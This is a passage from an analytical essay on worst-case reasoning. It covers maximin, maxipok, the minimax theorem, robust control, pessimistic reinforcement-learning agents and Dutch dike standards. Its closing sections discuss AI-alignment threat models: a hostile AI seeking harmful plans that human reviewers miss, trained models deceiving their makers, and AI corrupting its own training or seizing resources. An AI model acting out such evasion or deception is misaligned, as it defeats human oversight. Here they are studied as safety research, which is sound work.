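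One objection is that the argument for maximin is trivial. If Rawls's three conditions hold in full, the chooser gives up almost nothing by taking precautions, and anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Gardiner's supporters can answer that the cost only has to be manageable, as he said of climate change. Sunstein disagrees because he expects that applying maximin to the climate would make energy much more expensive and increase poverty, so governments could hardly care "very little" about the cost. To use maximin for expensive decisions, its defenders have to drop or weaken Rawls's second condition, and they need a new argument for doing so.

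Economists have also objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin. Richard Musgrave, for example, wrote in 1974 that people might well accept a lower guaranteed minimum for a chance of larger gains. Sunstein illustrates the objection with a choice between two options. The first offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. The second is certain to have a very bad outcome, but one slightly better than terrible. A person following maximin would choose the second.

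Sunstein replies that this example supplies probabilities, whereas under Knightian uncertainty there are none to ignore. But he concedes that the objection has force when people can put bounds on the probability. If they know that the chance of disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would still require them to try to eliminate it, almost regardless of what they had to sacrifice. The reply therefore helps only those who think that nobody can give even a rough range for the risk from AI, so it doesn't help anyone who takes Christiano's estimates seriously.

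Other critics deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Harsanyi asks the reader to choose between two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Someone who picks the first acts as if the candidate had at least a 50% chance of winning, and someone who picks the second acts as if the chance were at most 50%. On this view, people cannot avoid using probabilities, so they may as well choose them carefully.

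Sunstein answers that a choice reveals what someone believes, but that the belief may have no basis. An observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. He borrows another example from Elster, who thought that a political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would think of acting on the number. These examples show that a probability can be worthless, but not that someone who ignores it will decide better, and Harsanyi could still ask what the chooser should use instead. Sunstein himself thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation, where officials can often say something like "above 1% but below 5%".

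The strongest objection to maximin is that it can sacrifice large benefits to avoid small losses. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million, and nobody knows how likely either is. A regulator following maximin would ban it, since a ban loses nothing. Sunstein would allow it if a $10 million loss is not serious. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of lesser hazards with known probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin, it may spend so much on preventing the first catastrophe that it has nothing left for hazards that are very likely to occur.

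Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would give up by guarding against it. This approach is close to minimax regret. In the example of the new technology, a ban could cost $2 billion a year in missed benefits, while approval could cost at most $10 million.

AI is a much harder case because both figures may be enormous. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst-case scenarios would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which counts against maximin by his own test. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent. He names AI as an example, and admits that decision theory cannot supply this judgement. His recommendation is also weaker than maximin, because a government can take strong measures against a catastrophe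 without giving up everything else to make it impossible.

### Bostrom's alternative

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives high priority to preventing the worst outcomes but rejects maximin. By an *existential risk* he means a danger that intelligent life from Earth will die out early, or that it will permanently lose most of its potential for a good future. He says people who have studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10–20%, though such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement.

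Bostrom objects to maximin because no action can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. For example, a change in the structure of empty space may have begun in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and could destroy the Earth at any moment. Since extinction is a possible outcome of every action, choosing the action with the best worst case would mean assuming that extinction is about to happen and doing whatever is best in the time that remains. Bostrom concludes that under maximin everyone ought to start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

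A defender of maximin could use Gardiner's requirement to rule out the collapse of empty space as unrealistic, but that would not help if extinction by AI is realistic and every available policy leaves some chance of it. Under maximin, making extinction less likely would then not count in a policy's favor, just as the student had no reason to prefer the school where she would probably succeed.

Bostrom proposes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb *maxipok* and justifies it by expected value. Even if humanity never leaves the Earth, he estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. He concludes that people who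 act for humanity's sake should usually put existential safety first, though he does not claim that the rule always holds.

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi challenged maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine that terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. Under maxipok, people should set up the government, even though the expected loss is greater than the expected gain.

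MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, *x* is the action and *b* is doing nothing. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action changes expected value by

$$(P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

If a free future has a value of 1, the world government scores (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the change in *P*.

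Ignoring the second term would do little harm if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or about as good as possible. Bostrom suggested something like this when he wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful where likely futures are either very good or very bad. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide this way. Groups with different values might split the resources of space, for example, and only some might use their share well. A permanent dictator might produce a society of almost any quality. MacAskill and Assadi still consider existential risk important, but they want people to work also on which values and institutions become permanent, and on who holds power when that happens.

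Their argument is much more damaging to maxipok than to expected-value reasoning, which they use themselves. It doesn't support maximin either. If extinction by terrorists were the only possible catastrophe, maximin would also favour the world government, even if the risk were one in a billion.

### Larger harms and lower thresholds

People can take unlikely disasters very seriously and still use probabilities. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge research centres on the future of AI and on existential risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He thought the editors had dismissed the risk without the expertise to be sure enough that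 it was negligible.

Expected-value reasoning leads directly to his principle. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would prevent a harm of size *H* that otherwise has probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking if *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, that is, if *p* is greater than *c*/*H*. For a precaution that costs $1 million, the threshold is 10% if the harm is $10 million, and 1 in 10,000 if the harm is $10 billion. Maximin has no such threshold, because any possibility of the harm is enough to justify the precaution.

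Price illustrates what can happen when people ignore the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

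Price suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He offers that figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. It makes sense as an upper limit because a 1-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, far more than the expected deaths on a single flight.

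Price also thinks that people who want to set the risk aside must meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want others to take it seriously, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly investigating one. That is a reasonable standard for deciding what to investigate, but it does not settle whether to ban a technology, because a ban can have serious downsides that also need to be weighed.

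His principle becomes harder to apply when the stakes are as large as those Bostrom describes. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, even a one-in-10-billion chance of it is an expected loss of a million lives, so almost any extinction scenario might seem to deserve attention. Someone who reasons this way can end up nearly as preoccupied with the worst case as a follower of maximin. But because they weigh probabilities, they would still work on a 1-in-100 danger before a one-in-10-billion one if both were equally bad and equally easy to reduce.

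## Where the two ideas share their mathematics

An engineer looking for the most robust system wants the smallest maximum loss, and a person who follows maximin wants the largest minimum value:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{x \in X} L(f,x) \qquad\qquad \max_{a}\;\min_{s}\, v(a,s)$$

If we count a loss as a negative value, the two formulas have the same form, so engineers and economists can use the same theorems and often the same algorithms. But *x* is an input to a system and *s* is a state of the world, and this difference affects how much sense it makes to plan for the worst case.

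### Inputs and states of the world

Like the thief at the car dealership, a fraudster who fools the company's invoice program once can do it again and again. Engineers can also look for inputs that fool it before the program goes into use, and repair it when they find some.

The hospital board deciding whether to buy a program cannot try out the future in this way. It doesn't know whether nurses will come to rely on the program, but nobody is searching for the outcome that would hurt the hospital most. If the worst state is improbable, it usually stays improbable whatever the board chooses. The board may still have reasons to plan for that state, but it lacks the company's reason, which is that somebody may bring about the worst case on purpose.

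Maximin also always selects an option, whereas a robustness requirement can reject every system on offer.

### Tossing a coin between two systems

Suppose the company has two fraud detectors but can run only one on each invoice. Detector A catches duplicates but misses forged invoices, and detector B does the reverse. The loss is 1 if a fraudulent invoice gets through and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Forged invoice | Duplicate invoice | Worst-case loss |
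|---|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always use B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for each invoice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Either detector alone has a worst-case loss of 1. If the company instead uses A with probability *p*, its expected loss is *p* on a forged invoice and 1 − *p* on a duplicate. The larger of these two losses is smallest when *p* is 1/2.

The fraudster's side of the problem gives the same number. If a fraction *q* of fraudulent invoices are forged and the rest are duplicates, A's average loss is *q* and B's is 1 − *q*. A company that knew *q* would use the better detector, so its average loss would be highest, at 1/2, when *q* is 1/2. This even mixture is called the *least favourable distribution*.

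The *minimax theorem*, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that the two numbers agree whenever the systems and inputs are finite in number:

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{x \in X}\;\mathbb{E}_{f \sim p}[L(f,x)] \;=\; \max_{q}\;\min_{f \in F}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[L(f,x)]$$

Here *F* is the set of available systems, *p* is a probability distribution over them, and *q* is a distribution over inputs. The left side is the lowest expected loss that a random choice of system can guarantee on every input. The right side is the expected loss of the best single system under the least favourable distribution of inputs.

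In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao applied the theorem to algorithms, with running time as the loss. *Yao's principle* states that the best expected time a randomized algorithm can guarantee on its worst input equals the best average time a fixed algorithm can achieve on the hardest distribution of inputs. *Lecture 7* (He, 2005) proves both the theorem and the principle.

Yao's principle can be used to show that a worst-case guarantee is impossible. Suppose a prize is in one of 100 boxes and a program has to find it by opening them. If the prize is equally likely to be in any box, every fixed order takes at least 50.5 openings on average. So no randomized order can guarantee an average below 50.5 wherever the prize is. Opening the boxes in a uniformly random order takes exactly 50.5 openings on average, whichever box holds the prize.

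The coin toss protects the company only if the fraudster has to choose without knowing the result. If he can find out which detector will check his invoice, he gets through every time and the worst-case loss is 1 again. The company therefore has to specify in its threat model whether he can find this out. Even if he can't, half of the fraudulent invoices get through, which may be far too many.

The farmer choosing between a crop that fails in a drought and one that fails in a flood faces the same table. The weather cannot react to his coin toss, but he plants only once, so if the coin picks a single crop, he may lose all of it. If he could plant half his land with each crop, he would be sure of half a harvest. Both plans have an expected loss of 1/2, but a farmer who needs half a harvest to survive has a strong reason to divide his land. The difference is much smaller for the company, because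 it tosses the coin thousands of times.

### What a cautious choice reveals

Harsanyi thought that people who follow maximin effectively treat the worst outcome as nearly certain. The minimax theorem suggests less extreme beliefs. The company's expected loss is the same as if it thought forged and duplicate invoices were equally likely and chose its detector by expected value.

But a company that really held this belief would have no reason to toss a coin, because always using A would look just as good. The theorem shows only that two numbers are equal, not that a cautious person believes in the least favourable distribution or that someone who believes in it is cautious.

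In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (2004), the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent found a closer match in a class of problems common in economics. In these problems, a person who wants a decision that works well across a set of models acts as though he were certain of one model, with probabilities distorted toward bad outcomes. Someone who fully trusts the original model but has a special dislike of risk would make the same decisions. An observer who saw only the decisions could not tell whether the person distrusted his model, believed a pessimistic one or had this special dislike of risk.

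### From engineering to economic policy

Hansen and Sargent took their method from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. A controller is a device, such as a thermostat, that keeps adjusting a system in response to measurements. By the 1970s engineers could calculate the controller with the best expected performance for a given model of the system and its random disturbances.

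The engineer John Doyle showed in 1978 that arbitrarily small errors in the model could make such a system unstable. Parrilo (2019), in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*, uses this result to explain why optimality is not enough. In the 1980s engineers developed *robust control*, which requires the controller to work acceptably for every model in a stated set. According to Parrilo's timeline, economists took up robustness in the 2000s and machine learning researchers followed around 2015.

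In Hansen and Sargent's version, a policy-maker plays a game against an imaginary opponent who interferes with the economy:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\left[r(y_t,u_t) + \theta\beta\, w_{t+1}^2\right]$$

The policy-maker chooses *u*, such as an interest rate, and *r* measures how well things go when the economy is in condition *y*. The number *β* gives later periods less weight. The opponent chooses *w*, which shifts the random shocks away from what the policy-maker's model predicts. He tries to make the total low, but the last term raises it with each distortion. When *θ* is large, distortions raise the total a lot, and the best policy is close to the ordinary one. When *θ* is smaller, the policy-maker has to prepare for larger errors in the model.

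Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, apply the same idea to doubts about which of several models is right. The opponent now changes the models' probabilities, and pays according to how far he moves them from the policy-maker's own. His best reply multiplies the probability of each model *m* by

$$e^{-U(m)/\xi}$$

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *U*(*m*) is the expected utility of the policy if *m* is right, and *ξ* sets the size of the fine. Suppose two models are equally likely, and a policy is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second. With *ξ* = 1 the second model's probability rises from 50% to 73%, and with *ξ* = 0.1 it rises to 99.995%. A very large *ξ* gives ordinary expected utility, while a very small one gives something close to maximin.

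A method for designing devices thus became a rule for choosing policies. People who order a robust controller can still use expected value to decide whether to build the machine it will control. But in Hansen and Sargent's game, the policy-maker takes the controller's place, so the worst-case calculation determines what happens to the public.

Another difference is where the set of possibilities comes from. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) gives the example of a hiker who walks one mile straight into a forest from a long, straight road, takes a nap and forgets which way he came. The road must touch a circle of radius one mile around him. If he walks a mile in any direction and then follows the circle, he may have to walk 7.28 miles to reach the road. The route with the shortest worst case takes at most about 6.40 miles.

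Geometry determines the hiker's possibilities, but economists usually have to construct theirs by taking a favourite model and including others within some distance of it. Barlevy notes that theory doesn't determine the model or the distance, though economists can make the choice less arbitrary by leaving out models that are clearly inconsistent with past data.

Robust policies can be mild. Suppose inflation is 2 points above target, and each point added to the interest rate will lower inflation by between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The robust choice, according to a formula Barlevy derives, is to raise the rate by 1.33 points, which leaves inflation at most 1.33 points above or below target. A central bank that knew each added point would lower inflation by exactly 1 point would raise the rate by 2 points. If the bank didn't know whether a higher rate would lower inflation or raise it, the robust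 choice would be to leave the rate alone. Barlevy used this kind of example to correct an impression from earlier research that fear of the worst case always leads to stronger action.

The economist Lars Svensson objected that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome of robust control". Barlevy replied that a policy-maker without probabilities cannot call a model unlikely, which is much the same reply that Sunstein gave to critics of maximin.

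The economist Christopher Sims wanted policy-makers to assign probabilities anyway, but he saw a use for robust rules. Policy-makers could work out which beliefs would justify the robust policy, then ask whether they might hold those beliefs. That seems a good way to use the link between caution and belief, but it doesn't always work. Barlevy points out that no set of beliefs about where the road lies would make the hiker's 6.40-mile route the shortest on average.

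Barlevy concludes that whether to use robust rules is a matter of taste, and suggests that engineers may like them because they treat things going wrong as an everyday event. An engineer can often give a reason beyond taste, since a controller may run for years and meet a wide range of disturbances. Taste is also a weak justification when a central bank acts for millions of people, who may not share its governor's attitude to risk. Buchak's argument about climate policy at least starts from the risk attitudes of the people the policy is meant to serve.

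### An agent that assumes the worst

Some researchers have built a pessimistic rule into the AI system. Their work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns to take actions that bring it more numerical reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that should avoid disasters its makers never thought to describe.

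The agent starts with a collection of models of the world and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities as it gathers evidence. At each step it ranks the models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total exceeds a fixed share *β*, which here measures pessimism rather than the weight of later periods. It then looks for the plan whose expected reward is highest under whichever of the remaining models is worst for that plan:

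$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in M_\beta} V(\pi,\nu)$$

*M*ᵦ is the set of models the agent has kept, and *V*(*π*, *ν*) is the expected reward of plan *π* if model *ν* is true, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. With *β* = 0.95, the agent keeps the first three and ignores the fourth. As in Gardiner's precautionary principle, probability is used only to decide which possibilities count. The set is restricted because Chris Gaskett had found in earlier experiments that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

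An agent this cautious may never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, such as a human, who can act in its place. At each step the agent randomly draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor, according to their probabilities. It hands over control if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a pessimistic value of zero.

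Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns twice as much, and the agent learns to choose heads more often.

Their safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event *E* that a computer could detect within set limits, one of the agent's models agrees with the truth until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience cannot count against that "doom model" relative to the true one while *E* has not happened. If the agent keeps the doom model, any plan that would immediately cause *E* has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that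 the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where *w*_E is the probability the agent gave the doom model at the start. If *w*_E is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires *β* to be 99.999%.

The proof applies to good events as well as disasters, so a very pessimistic agent may also decline to do something new and good. The proof does not cover a catastrophe that the mentor causes.

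Above all, the guarantee assumes that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter make this assumption more plausible by allowing enormous collections of models, but no real computer could handle collections that large. A practical version would have to leave models out, and one of the omitted models might describe a hacker who has found an input that makes the agent misbehave. An agent can therefore follow a maximin rule without having worst-case robustness.

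### When no hypothesis is exactly true

*Infra-Bayesianism*, developed by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators, weakens the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. They argue that an agent cannot model the world exactly, because the world contains the agent itself, along with people and machines at least as complicated. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Mathematically, it assigns each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

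*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe well how a cup moves when the robot pushes it, but they are unlikely to describe well how people will behave, especially once they have got used to the robot. A hypothesis can give precise probabilities for the cup and a range of probabilities for the people. The truth only has to be consistent with one such hypothesis.

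Appel and Kosoy measure an agent's regret against what a hypothesis *H* guarantees:

$$\max_{e}\left(T\cdot\max_a V_H(a) - \mathbb{E}_e\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\right)$$

*V*_H(*a*) is the lowest expected reward from action *a* if *H* holds, *r*ₜ is the agent's reward in round *t*, and *e* ranges over every environment consistent with *H*, including hostile ones that react to what the agent has done. For two kinds of problem, Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on regret that grow roughly with the square root of *T*, the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on regret per round falls to about a tenth. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already proved a bound of this form for a simpler setting. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient.

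An agent with low regret under every hypothesis does not have to be overly cautious in a friendly world. If people turn out to be predictable, and one of the hypotheses describes how, the agent will eventually earn at least about as much as that hypothesis guarantees. But the guarantee no longer applies if people behave in a way that every hypothesis excludes. A hypothesis that allows anything to happen is always true, but it guarantees almost nothing.

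### Choosing a pessimistic agent by expected value

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for very small problems. In their main test of learning, an agent repeatedly picks one of two levers. One gives 1 unit with a 70% chance and the other with a 30% chance, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 70% lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 units.

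The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which lever pays more, but none to whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for every possibility and choose by expected value. The figures are for Bayesian agents that always pick the lever that currently looks best.

| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
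|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched the well-informed Bayesian agent in the mostly risky setting and did far better than the misinformed one. In the mostly safe setting, its caution led it to needlessly avoid a good lever.

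A designer who reasons by expected value could still choose it. Suppose she plans to use a Bayesian agent that starts at 1%, but suspects that this figure is badly wrong and that the world is almost certainly risky. Let *z* be the probability that her suspicion is right. If she treats the medians as averages, which is only a rough guide, the pessimistic agent is better when

$$9.6z + 39.6(1-z) < 609.6z + 0.4(1-z)$$

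This holds when *z* is above about 6%. She can prefer an agent that follows maximin without following it herself or expecting disaster.

The designer could instead give the Bayesian agent her own probability that the world is risky. The results are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous lever in a risky world, which means an expected loss of 10 units per pull against a gain of 0.4 in ordinary winnings. A Bayesian agent that knew which lever paid more would therefore avoid the dangerous one whenever it thought a risky world more than 4% likely. It would be as cautious as the designer wanted, and it could become bolder if the evidence showed the world to be safe. On expected-value grounds, the pessimistic agent is attractive mainly when the designer cannot rely on the Bayesian agent to start with sensible probabilities.

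## Why someone who weighs probabilities may demand worst-case robustness

People who choose only by expected value can have good reason to demand worst-case robustness. In the example of the company with two invoice programs, System B costs $0.01 per ordinary invoice, compared with $0.10 for System A. But each of B's rare mistakes sends $100,000 to a stranger, which gives fraudsters an incentive to trigger those mistakes and collect the money.

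### How an attacker changes the average

Suppose a share *a* of the invoices comes from fraudsters, and each of their attempts finds the program's worst input with probability *q*. If the failed attempts do no more harm than ordinary invoices, the expected loss per invoice is

$$(1-aq)\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(f,x)] \;+\; aq\;\max_{x \in X} L(f,x)$$

This is a weighted average of the average-case and worst-case scores, with weight *aq* on the worst case. B's expected loss is about 0.01 + 100,000*aq* dollars and A's is about 0.10 + 10*aq*, so A is better once *aq* exceeds roughly 9 in 10 million. If every attempt succeeded, A would be better once more than about one invoice in 1.1 million was fraudulent. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, the threshold would be about one invoice in 11,000.

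The threshold is so low because B's mistakes are so expensive. By chance, B makes a mistake on one in every 10 million invoices. Attackers only have to raise that rate to one in a million for B to cost as much as A.

The company doesn't need precise values for *a* and *q*. If its estimate of *aq* ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, A would be better across the whole range. The value of *a* also depends on which program the company uses, since one that can pay a stranger $100,000 will attract more fraudsters than one whose mistakes cost $10 to correct.

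So the case for worst-case robustness is strong when somebody is searching for failures, a single failure does great harm, and little of the loss can be recovered. The last condition makes a large difference. If the bank could get back 90% of each stolen payment, each of B's mistakes would cost $10,000, and *aq* would have to reach about 1 in 100,000 before A was better.

The company might also be able to repair B after the first theft. It would then lose $100,000 only once, and B's savings of $0.09 per invoice would cover that loss after about 1.1 million invoices. A company that handles tens of millions of invoices could sensibly choose B even if it were sure of one theft.

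### When average performance is enough

For image classifiers, the same calculation can favor the less robust model. In the comparison of training methods described earlier, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 11 percentage points and raised it under attack by about 46. If every wrong label does the same harm, the adversarially trained model is better only when attackers alter more than about 19% of the pictures. Hardly any holiday photo-sorting app faces attacks at that rate. If a wrong label under attack did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold would drop to about one picture in 4,200.

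In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a setting in which only average behaviour matters. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about how the system behaves over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A song recommender fits this description, because a week of bad recommendations does no lasting damage.

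This condition is demanding for AI in general. It requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources from people, so that retraining always comes before anything irreversible. Christiano proposed the setting as a simplified research problem.

Sometimes a cheap safeguard can take the place of a robust program. If a clerk had to approve every payment above $1,000 and reliably caught the bad ones, B could lose at most $1,000 on an invoice. B and the clerk together would be robust in the worst case, even if B alone was not.

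### How high to build a dike

Dutch engineers faced a similar choice after 1 February 1953, when a North Sea flood broke the country's dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Until a few decades before the flood, engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood on record there. That is a worst-case standard whose set of inputs is the historical record, and the 1953 flood rose far above any earlier flood in that record.

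A committee that the government appointed in 1940 had concluded that floods have no upper limit of any practical use, so no dike could be robust to every flood. Van Dantzig was a mathematician whose institute in Amsterdam advised the commission that planned the new defences. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), he therefore looked for the dike height that minimises the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods.

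Records of high tides at Hook of Holland suggested that the chance of a flood falls exponentially with the height of the dike. If engineers raise a dike by *X* metres, the total cost in Van Dantzig's simplest version is

$$I_0 + kX + \frac{p_0\,V\,e^{-\alpha X}}{\delta}$$

Here *I*₀ is the cost of starting work, *k* is the cost of each metre, *p*₀ is the present chance of a flood in any year, and *V* is the loss if one happens. The number *α* measures how quickly the chance falls with height, and *δ* is the interest rate, which turns losses in future years into a sum today. The total is lowest when

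$$X = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{\alpha\,p_0 V}{\delta k}$$

Van Dantzig gave a cautious set of figures for the central part of the country: a 0.38% yearly chance of a flood, a loss of 20 billion guilders, an interest rate of 2% after allowing for economic growth, and a cost of 42 million guilders for each added metre. The loss figure already includes a doubling to allow for human lives and other things without a market price. With his *α* of 2.6, each added metre divides the chance of a flood by about 13. The table applies the simple formula to these figures, in millions of guilders.

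| Dike raised by | Expected cost of future floods | Saving from the last metre | Cost of the last metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 3,800 | | |
| 1 m | 282 | 3,518 | 42 |
| 2 m | 21 | 261 | 42 |
| 3 m | 1.6 | 19 | 42 |

The third metre costs more than it saves. The best choice is to raise the dike by about 2.1 metres, which leaves a 1-in-62,000 chance of a flood each year. Builders can then work to a worst-case robustness requirement that the dike must hold against every flood up to a stated height, with that height chosen on the basis of expected cost.

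Van Dantzig's full calculation also allowed for the land's slow sinking. Since he knew many of the constants only roughly, he took the least favourable realistic value of each, which he called a minimax problem. The calculation gave a dike height of 6.73 metres above the standard level, compared with 4.25 metres for the existing dikes. He considered that combination of extremes "rather pessimistic" and judged about 6 metres to be safe enough. So he used worst-case reasoning to check an expected-cost calculation, but not to set the final height.

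He had doubts about using expected cost at all. It ignores how widely the possible losses vary, and a country makes too few decisions of this kind for good and bad luck to even out. He also worried that a flood could leave the country without the resources to reclaim its land. The loss would then jump sharply, and he could not say at what point that would happen or how likely it was. He left the allowance for lives and social disruption to the authorities. That allowance has little effect on the height, which depends on the logarithm of *V*, so doubling the loss adds only 27 centimetres.

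The analysis is weaker on the shape of the extreme tail. The highest recorded floods tended to lie above the line that fitted the rest, perhaps because a different kind of storm caused them. Researchers at Van Dantzig's institute fitted a new line to storms of that kind, but he still had to extend it to floods that nobody had seen.

His work became the foundation of Dutch flood standards. According to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, the legal limits ranged from a 1-in-1,250 chance of flooding per year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 in the crowded west. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam later called the original solution "both incomplete and wrong" because of how it handled economic growth. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) explains that the expected yearly loss should stay within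 fixed bounds, so the permitted chance of a flood has to fall as the property behind the dike becomes more valuable. By the same reasoning, a failure rate that was acceptable when a program paid small invoices may be too high once it pays large ones.

Old tide records are useful evidence about future floods because the height of the sea does not depend on how strong the dikes are. An attacker who controlled the sea and knew that a dike would hold up to 6 metres would send a flood of 6.1 metres. A designer facing such an attacker cannot estimate the chance of failure from the frequency of past floods.

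### Reasons for assuming the worst

An adversary is only one of the reasons people give for assuming the worst about AI. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, listed six and complained that people often conflate them. His colleague Mary Phuong proposed separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to concentrate on cases where they do. The table sorts his reasons this way.

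| Reason | Example | Belief or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | A hostile AI looks for a harmful plan that ten human reviewers will miss | Belief |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most of the AI systems that training could produce would deceive their makers | Belief |
| People plan too optimistically (the "planning fallacy") | A team expects its safety work to go more smoothly than such work usually does | Belief |
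| A general solution should rest on few assumptions | Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message | Effort |
| Work makes more difference in some scenarios than in others | A researcher who expects success prepares for a world where alignment is hard | Effort |
| Many unlikely failures add up | A terrorist joins the workers who label an AI's training data | Effort |

The invoice example illustrates the argument from optimisation. Shlegeris argues that even if only a tiny fraction of an AI's possible actions would be disastrous, this is not reassuring if a powerful process is selecting for exactly those actions. To rebut him, a critic would have to show that no such process exists (*a* is zero), that no disastrous action is available (the maximum loss is small), or that the disastrous actions are too hard to find (*q* is close to zero).

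A claim that most possibilities are bad works differently, as Shlegeris realised after confusing the two kinds of claim himself. Training searches through possible AI models, but it isn't aimed at finding a dangerous one. If half the models it might find were safe, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The forecast therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, and critics can dispute it by arguing about that proportion.

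Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, pointed to the planning fallacy, which is a general reason to expect things to go worse. It gives the company reason to expect more trouble from both invoice programs, but no particular reason to prefer A.

Cryptographers who assume an eavesdropper on every line don't believe that one is there. A method that works under this assumption will also work in milder conditions. If they can't find one, they learn that people who want privacy must keep eavesdroppers off the line in some other way. In a parallel that Shlegeris gives from AI, researchers may design a training method on the assumption that nobody can inspect what happens inside a model, because they want an alternative in case inspection fails.

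The reasoning about where work makes a difference can even lead away from the worst case. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-d)}}$$

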